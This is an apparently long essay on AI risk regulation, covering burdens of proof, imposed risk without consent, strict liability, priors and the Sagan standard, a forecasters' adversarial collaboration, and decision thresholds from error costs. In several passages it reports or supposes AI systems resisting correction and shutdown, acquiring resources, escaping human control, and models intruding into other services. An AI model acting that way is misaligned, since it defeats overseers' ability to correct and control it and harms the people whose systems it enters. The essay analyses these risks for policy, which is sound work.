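Step 1 is easiest to accept when the belief is religious, and less convincing when the belief concerns a danger to other people. Suppose engineers disagree about whether a dam will hold, and the government orders the owner to lower the water before they settle the matter. Few people would call the order illegitimate, even though a reasonable person could reject the pessimistic estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that the engineers can draw on past dam failures. That is true, but then the legitimacy of a restriction depends on the quality of the evidence, and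 disagreement among reasonable people is not enough to rule it out.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn the essay, and in September 2026 they still included it among the "foundational essays" in *At a glance*, a list of their most important writing. Their later work is more flexible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they repeated the principle but conceded that people can debate how important justification is. They went further in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the Institute, where they accepted that precaution is sometimes warranted. They now say that a policy needs stronger justification the more it has of three features: it acts on anticipated harm, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses normal lawmaking. On this scale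 they rate voluntary testing before release as fairly mild, and they call export controls on chips "modest".

The point about responsibility matters more for some dangers than for others. If a criminal misuses a model, restrictions on its developer burden a toolmaker, much as the U.S. government's old controls on encryption software burdened programmers. But if an AI system escapes human control, the developer made the thing that did the harm, and there is no outside culprit. Responsibility should therefore provide a stronger justification for rules against loss of control than for rules against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that loss of control is also the most speculative of these risks, which makes rules against it harder to justify.

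They would rather invest in resilience by helping hospitals, schools and power grids withstand attacks and recover from them. They count it as an advantage that this "does not impose costs on AI companies". The public would largely pay instead, and anyone who thinks that those who create a risk should answer for it will object that the companies should pay.

### Imposing a risk without consent

An October 2026 article in Common Dreams makes this objection about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to the article, which cites Reuters, Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who reads the warning can decide not to buy, but the warning does nothing for the public, which "bears the catastrophic risk without ever having been asked".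 The writer wants Congress to postpone the sale until it has set up licensing, independent safety evaluation and liability for frontier models.

The article also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. His estimate weakens the objection about controversial beliefs, because a company can hardly complain that a government is forcing on it a belief its own chief executive holds. A rival company whose leaders think the danger is imaginary could still complain.

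A ban on imposing risks, taken literally, would make ordinary life impossible. Drivers endanger pedestrians, airlines endanger people under their flight paths, and people with colds board trains without asking the other passengers. In his 2022 essay for the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who observed that people who had to know in advance how everything would turn out could never do anything. Asking each person for consent wouldn't help either, since one refusal among eight billion people would stop any project.

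People who defend the principle therefore have to say why these everyday risks are acceptable, and whether the same reasons apply to AI. The size of the risk can't be the only reason, because traffic kills more than a million people a year, or roughly 1 in 7,000 worldwide. People accept traffic partly because most of them use the roads and impose similar risks on each other, and partly because legislatures set the rules and can change them, and injured people can claim compensation. Many people benefit from AI too, but only a few companies build frontier models, so the public doesn't impose a comparable risk in return, and nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction.

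The size of the risk still matters. "Really, really badly" need not mean that everyone would die, but if it did, a 25 percent chance would equal each person's risk of dying in traffic over more than 1,700 years. If the chance were one in a million, it would be less than 1 percent of a single year's traffic risk, and each person would have little reason to object on their own behalf. Even then, extinction would differ from the same expected number of deaths spread over many accidents, because nobody would survive it.

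These comparisons leave a narrower principle that is easier to defend. It covers risks that are much greater than the ones people already accept from one another and whose harm nobody could compensate. Consent has to come through a legislature or similar body, because asking everyone is impossible. Advocates of restriction must first give a reason to think that a technology belongs in this class, since otherwise anyone could stop any project by imagining a disaster. They therefore have a burden of production even under the principle that suits them best. Once they meet it, the developer has the burden of persuasion.

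Bostrom's comparison with surgery also raises the difficulty that people who die of cancer during a pause haven't consented to the pause either. One answer is that exposing someone to a new danger is worse than failing to rescue them from an old one. Most people would agree, but a government that blocks a cure is actively preventing a rescue.

### Paying for harm instead of proving safety

Under strict liability, a developer could build without permission but would have to pay for the harm it caused. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposed on July 29 that this rule apply to AI, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and several other services. OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible.

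In most American injury cases, the victim must show negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. But some activities, which lawyers call ultrahazardous or abnormally dangerous, remain dangerous however careful people are, and those who carry them out are liable for the resulting harm even if they took reasonable care. For example, a crew blasting a tunnel with dynamite may take every precaution and still send debris through somebody's roof. The crew doesn't have to prove beforehand that the blast will be safe, but it is liable for the damage. The homeowner still has to show that the blast caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

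Porcaro argues that advanced AI fits this description because its makers admit that safeguards will be imperfect. Strict liability would also spare juries from using the latest research to work out what a careful developer would have done. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable, which would let a victim collect the full amount from either.

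The liability rule can change a company's decision before anything goes wrong. Suppose releasing a model would earn $50 million and has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so a company that has to pay for any damage would lose money on average by releasing the model, and would want to reduce the risk first. Under a negligence rule, a company that had taken reasonable care would expect to pay nothing, so it would release the model.

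Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to risks of physical harm and not to stolen data, so they would have to extend it to cover most hacking. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that it may be hard to establish what caused a harm and that liability can discourage useful technology. Thierer generally prefers remedies after harm to restrictions before it. Yet in testimony to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress, Thierer (2024) asked for a moratorium on new AI liability schemes as well as on new licensing systems. He thinks existing law can handle many of the problems. But his case for letting people innovate first depends on the law being able to deal with harm later, so he has less reason than most to rule out stronger liability.

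A catastrophe creates a more basic problem, because a company can't pay for a harm that exceeds everything it owns. The article in Common Dreams points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that somebody can pay for the harm afterwards. It puts Anthropic's expected valuation near $2 trillion. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, 200,000 deaths would use up that sum. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so their losses would be no greater if 200 million people died. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or collect damages. Porcaro says that his proposal doesn't address existential risk.

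A legislature could make developers buy insurance before they release a model. An insurer would want evidence of safety before selling the policy, so this would bring back some of the proof before release that strict liability was supposed to replace. Insurance would help with large accidents but not with the worst catastrophes, because insurers can run out of money.

### Where the two principles conflict

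For most AI products, someone who believes in permissionless innovation and someone who objects to imposed risks can agree on the same rule, that companies may release the product but must pay for any harm it does. They may also agree when a catastrophic danger is obvious, since Thierer accepts strict controls on autonomous weapons. They disagree about harms that nobody could compensate for and whose probability reasonable people dispute. Thierer would let the company proceed until its critics had proved their case, whereas someone who objects to imposed risks would stop the company until it had proved its own case, provided that the critics had first met their burden of production.

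In these cases, step 1 of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can support either side. They don't want a government to restrict a company because of a disputed belief that AI is dangerous. But a company that releases a dangerous system exposes the public to risk because of a disputed belief that the system is safe, and reasonable people can reject that belief too. For ordinary products, there is good reason to be more suspicious of governments than of companies, because governments can use force and tend to keep the powers they acquire, whereas a dissatisfied customer can leave. But people can't avoid a catastrophe by refusing to be customers, so developers of systems that might cause one owe the public a justification, just as a government owes one to the companies it restricts. A government that only requires testing needs less justification than one that imposes a ban, because it takes away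 less freedom.

There is already some agreement about fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their successors without human involvement. In September 2026, Narayanan wrote that it is arguably a better target for regulation than superintelligence or models trained with a certain amount of computing power. He welcomed OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the decision must depend on "informed democratic choices". OpenAI accepts, at least for this activity, that developers must show that it is safe and that the public must have a say.

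## Judging whether AI catastrophe is an extraordinary claim

Even people who think that developers owe the public a justification usually accept that critics must first bring some evidence of danger. How much evidence critics need depends partly on how improbable a catastrophe was to begin with. Skeptics can appeal to the Sagan standard, named after the astronomer Carl Sagan, which says that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Whether this standard counts against the critics depends on what makes a claim extraordinary.

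### From miracles to Bayes's theorem

In an essay on miracles published in 1748, the Scottish philosopher David Hume considered a witness who says he saw a dead man come back to life. Hume weighed the chance that the witness was lying or mistaken against the chance that the man had revived. He would believe the report only if it would be a greater miracle for it to be false. In the 1970s Marcello Truzzi wrote in a parapsychology journal that "an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof". Sagan gave the rule its familiar wording in a 1979 book, while discussing levitation, visits by aliens and razor blades that supposedly stay sharp inside pyramids.

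Deming (2016) points out in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* that Sagan never said what "extraordinary" meant. Truzzi said it meant "unexpected", but he conceded that what surprises people depends on their experience. Deming prefers a definition he finds in Hume, under which a claim is extraordinary only if a massive number of observations directly contradict it. A claim that is merely new doesn't qualify. Someone who has always lived in the tropics might find it incredible that water can turn solid, but they would be wrong to treat it like levitation.

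By Deming's definition, the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe isn't extraordinary, because nobody has observed how people fare alongside machines that surpass them at everything. But the definition is too narrow for deciding what to believe. If a stranger says he has just won the lottery, no observation contradicts him, but it is still sensible to doubt him. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) defines an extraordinary claim more broadly, as one with a low prior, meaning a low probability before we consider the evidence in question.

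Bayes's theorem then shows how much evidence such a claim needs:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that some evidence of danger has a ratio of 100. A person whose prior was 1 in 1,000 started with odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying those odds by 100 gives 100 to 999, or a probability of about 9 percent. A person whose prior was 1 in 10 started with odds of 1 to 9 and ends with odds of 100 to 9, or about 92 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they still disagree about whether the claim is probably true.

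| Prior | After evidence with a ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 | Ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 92% | 99% |

"Extraordinary evidence" in this sense means evidence with a very high likelihood ratio, and it needn't be dramatic. A newspaper's report of the winning lottery number is extraordinary evidence, because the paper would hardly ever print that exact number by mistake. By the same arithmetic, an extraordinary claim is just one with a low prior, so anyone who calls a claim extraordinary should give a reason for the low prior.

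### Two months of argument between forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, tested whether evidence and discussion could bring the two sides together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting near-term world events, and two experts. All 11 had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in an earlier tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

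The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls with someone from the other group every two weeks. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would usually be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the long-term risk. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes.

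The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either a population below 1 million or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, not because of the skeptics' arguments. Raising the median skeptic's estimate to 20 percent would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200.

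Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years explain little of it. One of the questions that would narrow it most was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average.

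The groups disagreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans in almost all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the skeptics expected it to take much longer for AI to surpass people in everything that matters, including physical tasks. They also thought AI was less likely to develop goals that would lead it to kill everyone, and were more confident that society would respond in time.

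Rosenberg and colleagues found underlying disagreements that went beyond AI. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Both groups accepted the Sagan standard but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside machines smarter than itself.

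This supports the view that the dispute is mainly about priors, but the participants also disagreed about the likelihood ratio of the evidence. If METR did find the dangerous abilities, the median skeptic would put the risk at 1 percent, ten times higher than if it didn't. Some of the concerned participants said they would become *less* worried, because the finding would show that testing works.

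Rosenberg and colleagues chose the project's participants for their disagreement, so the results don't show how common either view is. Nobody has shown that anyone can make accurate forecasts this far ahead. "Differences in worldview" is partly a name for whatever disagreement the other explanations didn't account for, and Rosenberg and colleagues write that they don't know what causes those differences.

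### Choosing a reference class

A common way to set a prior is to check how often the outcome occurred in a reference class, a group of similar past cases. Skeptics tend to put AI in the class of new technologies. People have invented many of these, often amid predictions of disaster, and none has wiped out humanity.

That record doesn't give a single probability, however. Under a simple rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that hasn't happened in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening on the next. If 100 past technologies were comparable to advanced AI, the rule gives about 1 percent. If only ten were, it gives about 8 percent. If each of the roughly 3,000 centuries that our species has survived counts as a trial, it gives about 0.03 percent for the next century. The rule is crude, but all three estimates start from the same lack of catastrophes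 and differ only in which past cases are treated as similar.

The fact that humanity has never gone extinct is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be around to observe anything else. Failed predictions of doom avoid this problem, since many of them were about disasters that would have left survivors. One of the skeptics mentioned the Y2K bug, which some people expected to cripple computers at the start of 2000. But programmers had spent years fixing it, so it is hard to know whether the alarm was false or the precautions worked.

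Proponents tend to compare AI to earlier cases of more capable agents arriving among less capable ones. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, often without anyone intending it. But plenty of other species survived. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration asked who would bother to hunt down every last cockroach. A concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out since humans appeared. The comparison also leaves out that people design AI, train it and decide whether to release it, whereas mammoths had no such control over humans. Even if people survived as cockroaches have, permanently losing control would still be a catastrophe.

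The choice of starting point also affects how people calculate. One concerned participant noticed that skeptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, which gives a low chance of extinction. Concerned people do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive, which gives a low chance of survival. Each method can be used to check the other. If four things must go wrong and each has a 50 percent chance, the probability of extinction is about 6 percent. If three things must go right and each has a 70 percent chance, the probability of survival is about 34 percent. The two should add up to 100 percent, so at least one of the lists is wrong, perhaps because it includes a step that humanity or the AI could do without.

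Neither class fits well enough to rule out the other. Another concerned participant sensibly concluded that the conflict between them should "cast doubt on extremely confident starting points". A person who gives even a one-in-ten weight to a class that implies a 20 percent risk can't consistently put the overall risk below 2 percent.

### Thorstad's case against rapid self-improvement

Thorstad gives a more specific reason for a low prior. He argues against the singularity hypothesis, which says that AI systems will improve their own intelligence at an accelerating rate until they far surpass humans. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the claimed speed and duration of growth after that. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18, and then approaches infinity. Thorstad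 calls such claims extraordinary and says their advocates must support them with many excellent reasons.

He has four more specific grounds for doubt:

- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one.
- One bottleneck can hold everything up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process is only ten times faster.
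- Growth runs into physical limits, such as energy supplies and the size of atoms.
- Large increases in computing power have bought much smaller increases in performance. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other fields, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains.

Rapid growth has misled forecasters before. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth to an infinite number of people by 2026.

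Thorstad then examines two leading defenses of the hypothesis and finds them too weak. In one, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in designers' ability can make large differences to what they design, and cited Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer. Thorstad replies that Turing is a single case from the field's earliest days, when the easy discoveries were still available.

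These are good reasons to doubt Bostrom's model. The fourth is weaker than it looks, because the result depends on the scale used. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, and a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in those odds. Calling the claim extraordinary does not add a separate reason, since the claim has a low prior only because of considerations like the other four.

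The best reply is that catastrophe doesn't require anything so extreme. *Rebooting the singularity*, a response to critics of the hypothesis, distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. According to the paper, the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, and the arguments for it are much more forceful. A million copies of a system about as capable as a good engineer, working day and night, might be very hard to control even if none of them was a thousand times smarter than a person.

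Growth can also accelerate while ideas become harder to find. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on improving AI, and that each time their ability doubles, research goes twice as fast. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, it takes three-quarters as long. Starting from a doubling that takes 12 months, the next ones take 9 months, then about 7, then about 5, and in theory any number of doublings would fit within four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the one before, progress slows down. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Bottlenecks and physical limits would eventually stop the acceleration, but perhaps not before AI had far surpassed people.

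Thorstad has shown that a confident prediction of an intelligence explosion needs strong support. His argument doesn't show that AI catastrophe as a whole has a low prior probability. A terrorist could use AI to make a biological weapon without the AI improving itself, and people could gradually hand over control to AI.

### Whether lasting control is the extraordinary claim

Proponents can argue that, under the Sagan standard, the claim that needs extraordinary evidence is that humans will remain in charge of a very capable AI. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind the fear of losing control as follows. It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI to do. Whatever goal it ends up with, staying switched on and acquiring resources would help it achieve that goal, so it would probably resist correction. If it were also far better than people at planning and persuasion,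 regaining control would be virtually impossible.

The claim does lack a good precedent. Voters control generals, and company boards control engineers who know far more than they do, but in these cases both sides are human, with similar abilities and many of the same interests. Skeptics answer that AI differs in ways that make control easier. Developers can test AI systems before release, and they train them on human writing, from which some skeptics in the adversarial collaboration expected the systems to absorb human values.

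Someone can consistently regard both "AI will cause human extinction" and "humans will control superintelligent AI indefinitely" as improbable, because both could be false. Humans might never build superintelligent AI, or they might lose control of it and survive. If the two claims were exact opposites, their probabilities would have to add up to 100 percent, and the two sides couldn't both be right that the other's claim is extraordinary.

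Many of the skeptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues studied seem to have held something like this view. When asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median skeptic answered 2450 and the median concerned participant 2045. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad, against 40 percent for the concerned group. So the skeptics expected people to keep control for centuries longer than the concerned group did, which is much easier to defend than a claim that people will keep control permanently.

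### What disagreement among experts implies

The 2022 tournament that preceded the project sampled opinion more broadly, because its organizers hadn't picked participants for their extreme views. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Surveys about timing also suggest that specialists don't consider human-level AI outlandish. In one that Thorstad cites, the median top-cited AI researcher gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2050.

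These figures predate much of the recent progress in AI, and neither group foresaw its speed. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. That is a reason to trust the superforecasters a little less on the pace of AI, but it is weak evidence about extinction, since a person can underestimate progress in mathematics and still be right that AI won't kill everyone. The wording of a survey can also limit what we can learn from it. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and gave them no way to reject all three.

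Expert opinion makes it hard to treat AI extinction like levitation, because physicists don't give levitation a 3 percent chance. Averaging the experts' and superforecasters' figures gives a risk of between 1 and 2 percent, depending on the method. That is about the chance of tossing six heads in a row, which people generally accept without extraordinary evidence. A skeptic who puts the risk at one in a million needs to explain why so many informed people are wrong by a factor of thousands.

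There are reasons to discount the experts' estimates. People who fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety, and those who work closely together may make the same mistakes. Knowing how to build a model doesn't make somebody good at predicting the fate of humanity. Each group in the adversarial collaboration gave little weight to the other's opinion for reasons like these. But the discount would have to be very large to make the remaining risk negligible.

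The Sagan standard therefore does little to weaken the modest claim that the risk is more than negligible, but it still applies to the claim that extinction is likely. Even the median member of the concerned group thought that humanity would probably survive the century, so a proponent who says otherwise needs stronger evidence than that group had.

### Replacing burdens with priors

If so much depends on priors, it may be better to argue about them openly. During the debate over an AI pause, one writer proposed online that people stop saying "the burden of proof is on you" and instead say "my prior is this, and here's why". The writer gave the example of someone who says that supporters of vaccination have the burden of proof because it is unusual to put something into your body. That person has chosen a reference class without saying so, and has implied that only the other side must defend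 its position. For an AI pause, people could discuss whether to start from the record of new technologies, from the way they would treat an approaching meteor, or from expert opinion.

Others replied that this makes it too easy to escape criticism. Someone who claims to have seen a unicorn could say that their prior for unicorns is high and that both views are equally valid. On this account, telling them they have the burden of proof is a way of saying what their prior ought to be. Another reply was that anyone who wants others to accept a claim owes them reasons, whichever side they are on.

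The proposal works well for disputes about what to believe. It makes the choice of reference class explicit and requires both skeptics and proponents to give reasons. The unicorn problem is manageable as long as people have to defend their priors, not just state them.

It works less well for decisions, because a regulator has to act while people's priors still differ, and agreeing on a probability wouldn't settle what to do. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Whether a 1% risk is too high depends on how much harm would result from being wrong in either direction.

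## Setting how much proof is enough from the cost of each mistake

An emergency room will keep a patient with chest pains under observation even though he is probably fine, but a jury must acquit a defendant who is only probably guilty. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas attributes this difference to the consequences of error. Sending home someone who is having a heart attack may kill him, so doctors accept many false alarms. Courts try to avoid convicting innocent people and accept that some guilty ones will go free as a result.

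In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price quotes this passage and applies it to AI. He writes that "asymmetric consequences of error properly lead to asymmetric burdens of proof", though he is mostly talking about what lawyers call the standard of proof.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that a danger has probability *p* of being real and that somebody must decide whether to act against it. They can make two mistakes:

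1. If they act and the danger isn't real, they have raised a false alarm, at a cost of *F*. The chance of this is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *F*.
2. If they do nothing and the danger is real, they have missed it, at a cost of *M*. The chance of this is *p*, so the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × *M*.

Acting is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

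*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, which matches the ordinary standard in civil cases. John Kaplan applied the same reasoning to criminal trials in 1968, as Koppl (2018) explains. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, jurors should be at least 91 percent sure before they convict.

Doctors use an equivalent rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Malaria can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat a patient for it even when the diagnosis isn't very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that doctors want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before they start.

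The medical version also helps define *M*. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited* that the benefit in the formula is the difference treatment makes to a patient who has the disease, which is less than the whole harm of the disease when the treatment doesn't work very well. Likewise, *M* should be the harm that acting would have prevented, minus the cost of acting. If a response costs the same whether or not the danger is real, the threshold is its cost divided by the harm it would prevent.

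### Three responses to one risk

Suppose a company is about to release a model that might help terrorists make a biological weapon, and that an attack would kill a million people. If we value each life at $10 million, the loss is $10 trillion. The government could require testing, delay the release for six months while the company adds safeguards, or ban all models of that class. The figures below are invented.

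| Response | Cost | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Better than doing nothing if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require testing | $100 million | $5 trillion | 1 in 50,000 |
| Delay the release | $20 billion | $8 trillion | 1 in 400 |
| Ban the class | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | 1 in 10 |

Someone who puts the probability at 1 in 1,000 and someone who puts it at 1 in 20 should both support testing and oppose the ban. They disagree only about the delay. The question "Has anyone proved that this model is dangerous?" therefore has no single answer, because the same evidence may be ample to justify one response and far too weak to justify another.

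The ban needs more proof than the table suggests if the delay is also available. The ban costs $980 billion more than the delay and prevents $2 trillion more harm, so it is the better choice only if the probability is above 49 percent. Someone who wants a ban has to show that cheaper measures would leave too much of the danger.

Testing also helps because the result can change the probability. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two probability thresholds that doctors use. They do nothing below the lower one, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between. Suppose a test of the model would detect the danger nine times in ten and raise a false alarm one time in ten. For the person who started at 1 in 1,000, a positive result would raise the probability to about 9 in 1,000, and they should then support the delay too.

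### The *Challenger* launch and Price's benchmark

Price sums up his principle as "Big bang, low bar," meaning that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. O-rings, the elastic seals in its booster rockets, had failed because of cold weather. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the supplier, Thiokol, had warned managers six months earlier that the seals could cause a catastrophe and loss of life.

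The day before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first and recommended a delay. One NASA official said he was "appalled", and another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers. A short delay would have done very little harm compared with the loss of seven lives and a shuttle, so modest evidence of danger should have been enough to stop the launch, but NASA's officials seem to have wanted much more.

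In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. (Price writes that managers "aimed for" the lower figure, but Feynman presents it as their estimate.) At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

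Feynman also criticized officials for treating earlier successes as proof of safety. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on previous flights, and officials accepted the same risk again because those flights had returned. He compared this to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the accident. If the risk on each flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 successes in a row was still 79 percent, so the record gave little reason to prefer the managers' estimate. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

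For AI that could threaten humanity, Price suggests a much stricter standard, based on commercial aviation. He assumes about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights, and offers this rate as "a very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk.

The benchmark shows how much safety people already expect, but it is hard to apply. The aviation figure is a risk per flight, and Price doesn't say whether the limit for AI would apply to each model, to each year or to the whole transition to superintelligence. Airlines also became this safe partly by investigating crashes. It takes about 30 million trials without a failure to show, from trials alone and with 95 percent confidence, that a failure rate is below 1 in 10 million. Airlines fly that often in a year, but nobody could launch that many superintelligences. Regulators do set very low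 numerical risk goals for nuclear reactors, but engineers know far more about how a reactor can fail than about how a superintelligence could.

### Whether a low bar would forbid almost anything

If the catastrophe in the example were human extinction, it would kill 8 billion people instead of a million, and each threshold in the table would be 8,000 times lower. A probability of only 1 in 80,000 would justify even the ban. Skeptics can fairly object that almost any new technology might fail such a test, since someone can always imagine a way for it to end the world.

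Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens an enormous harm if you refuse. However improbable you think the threat is, he can name a harm large enough to make paying look sensible. Price calls the objection reasonable and says that any practical reply must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He adds that the objection isn't really relevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny".

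The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives a similar reply in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing extinction-level harm. He adds that the argument doesn't need infinite losses, since many lesser outcomes would be bad enough. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that even risks of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 are too large to count as Pascalian. It suggests that 1 in 10 billion is probably small enough, but leaves the exact boundary open.

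These replies work against someone who accepts the estimates, but they don't help much against a skeptic who thinks the 5 percent is a guess. The size of the harm can't then substitute for a reliable estimate of its probability. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, even though one could presumably kill everyone too.

Very small probabilities can be reasons for or against a ban. If a 1 in 80,000 chance that AI will cause extinction is a reason to ban it, then a 1 in 80,000 chance that AI would prevent extinction, perhaps by stopping a pandemic, is an equally good reason not to. To choose between them, we need evidence about which is more likely. Even when the standard of proof is low, proponents still have a burden of production, which a merely possible story doesn't meet.

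### When the false alarm costs lives

In the worked example a false alarm cost only money, but delaying a useful technology can also kill people. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 31 million in six months. If the delayed model would have saved just 1 in 100 of those people, about 310,000 would die because of the delay. The delay would prevent 800,000 deaths if the danger were real, so the probability of danger needed to justify it would rise from 1 in 400 to about 39 percent. If the model would have saved only 1 in 10,000, that threshold would still be under 1 percent. So whoever opposes the delay on these grounds needs evidence about what this particular model would do for medicine, not just about the general promise of AI.

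The same 310,000 lives would count for much less when weighed against extinction. A delay that removed the danger would be worth the loss of those lives if the probability of extinction were above roughly 1 in 26,000. Bengio takes this view of medical progress in general. He accepts that AI may bring great benefits but would rather "find the cure for cancer a bit later" than risk everyone dying or losing their freedom.

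Bostrom's answer depends on how much safety researchers achieve with the extra time. In his models, the best delay is longest when their progress is fairly slow but real. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a similar choice for an AI lab. An extra month of research makes later development safer, but the lab remains exposed to some danger during that month, so waiting is worthwhile only if it removes more danger than it adds.

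Governments may also face different costs from the same delay. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rival states deciding whether to pause superintelligence development. Each state has a threshold of catastrophic risk above which pausing is its best response, and the result depends on the capability gap between them.

### Disputes over the costs themselves

The formula needs a value for how bad each mistake is, and people may disagree about those values as much as they do about the probability. In criminal law, they still disagree after centuries of practice. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* quotes Voltaire as preferring to acquit two guilty people over condemning one innocent person, and Benjamin Franklin as putting the number at a hundred. If a false conviction is twice as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold for conviction is 67 percent; if it is a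 hundred times as bad, the threshold is 99 percent. Findley (2018), in *Reducing Error*, criticizes Larry Laudan for concluding from meager data that false acquittals are a much bigger problem than false convictions.

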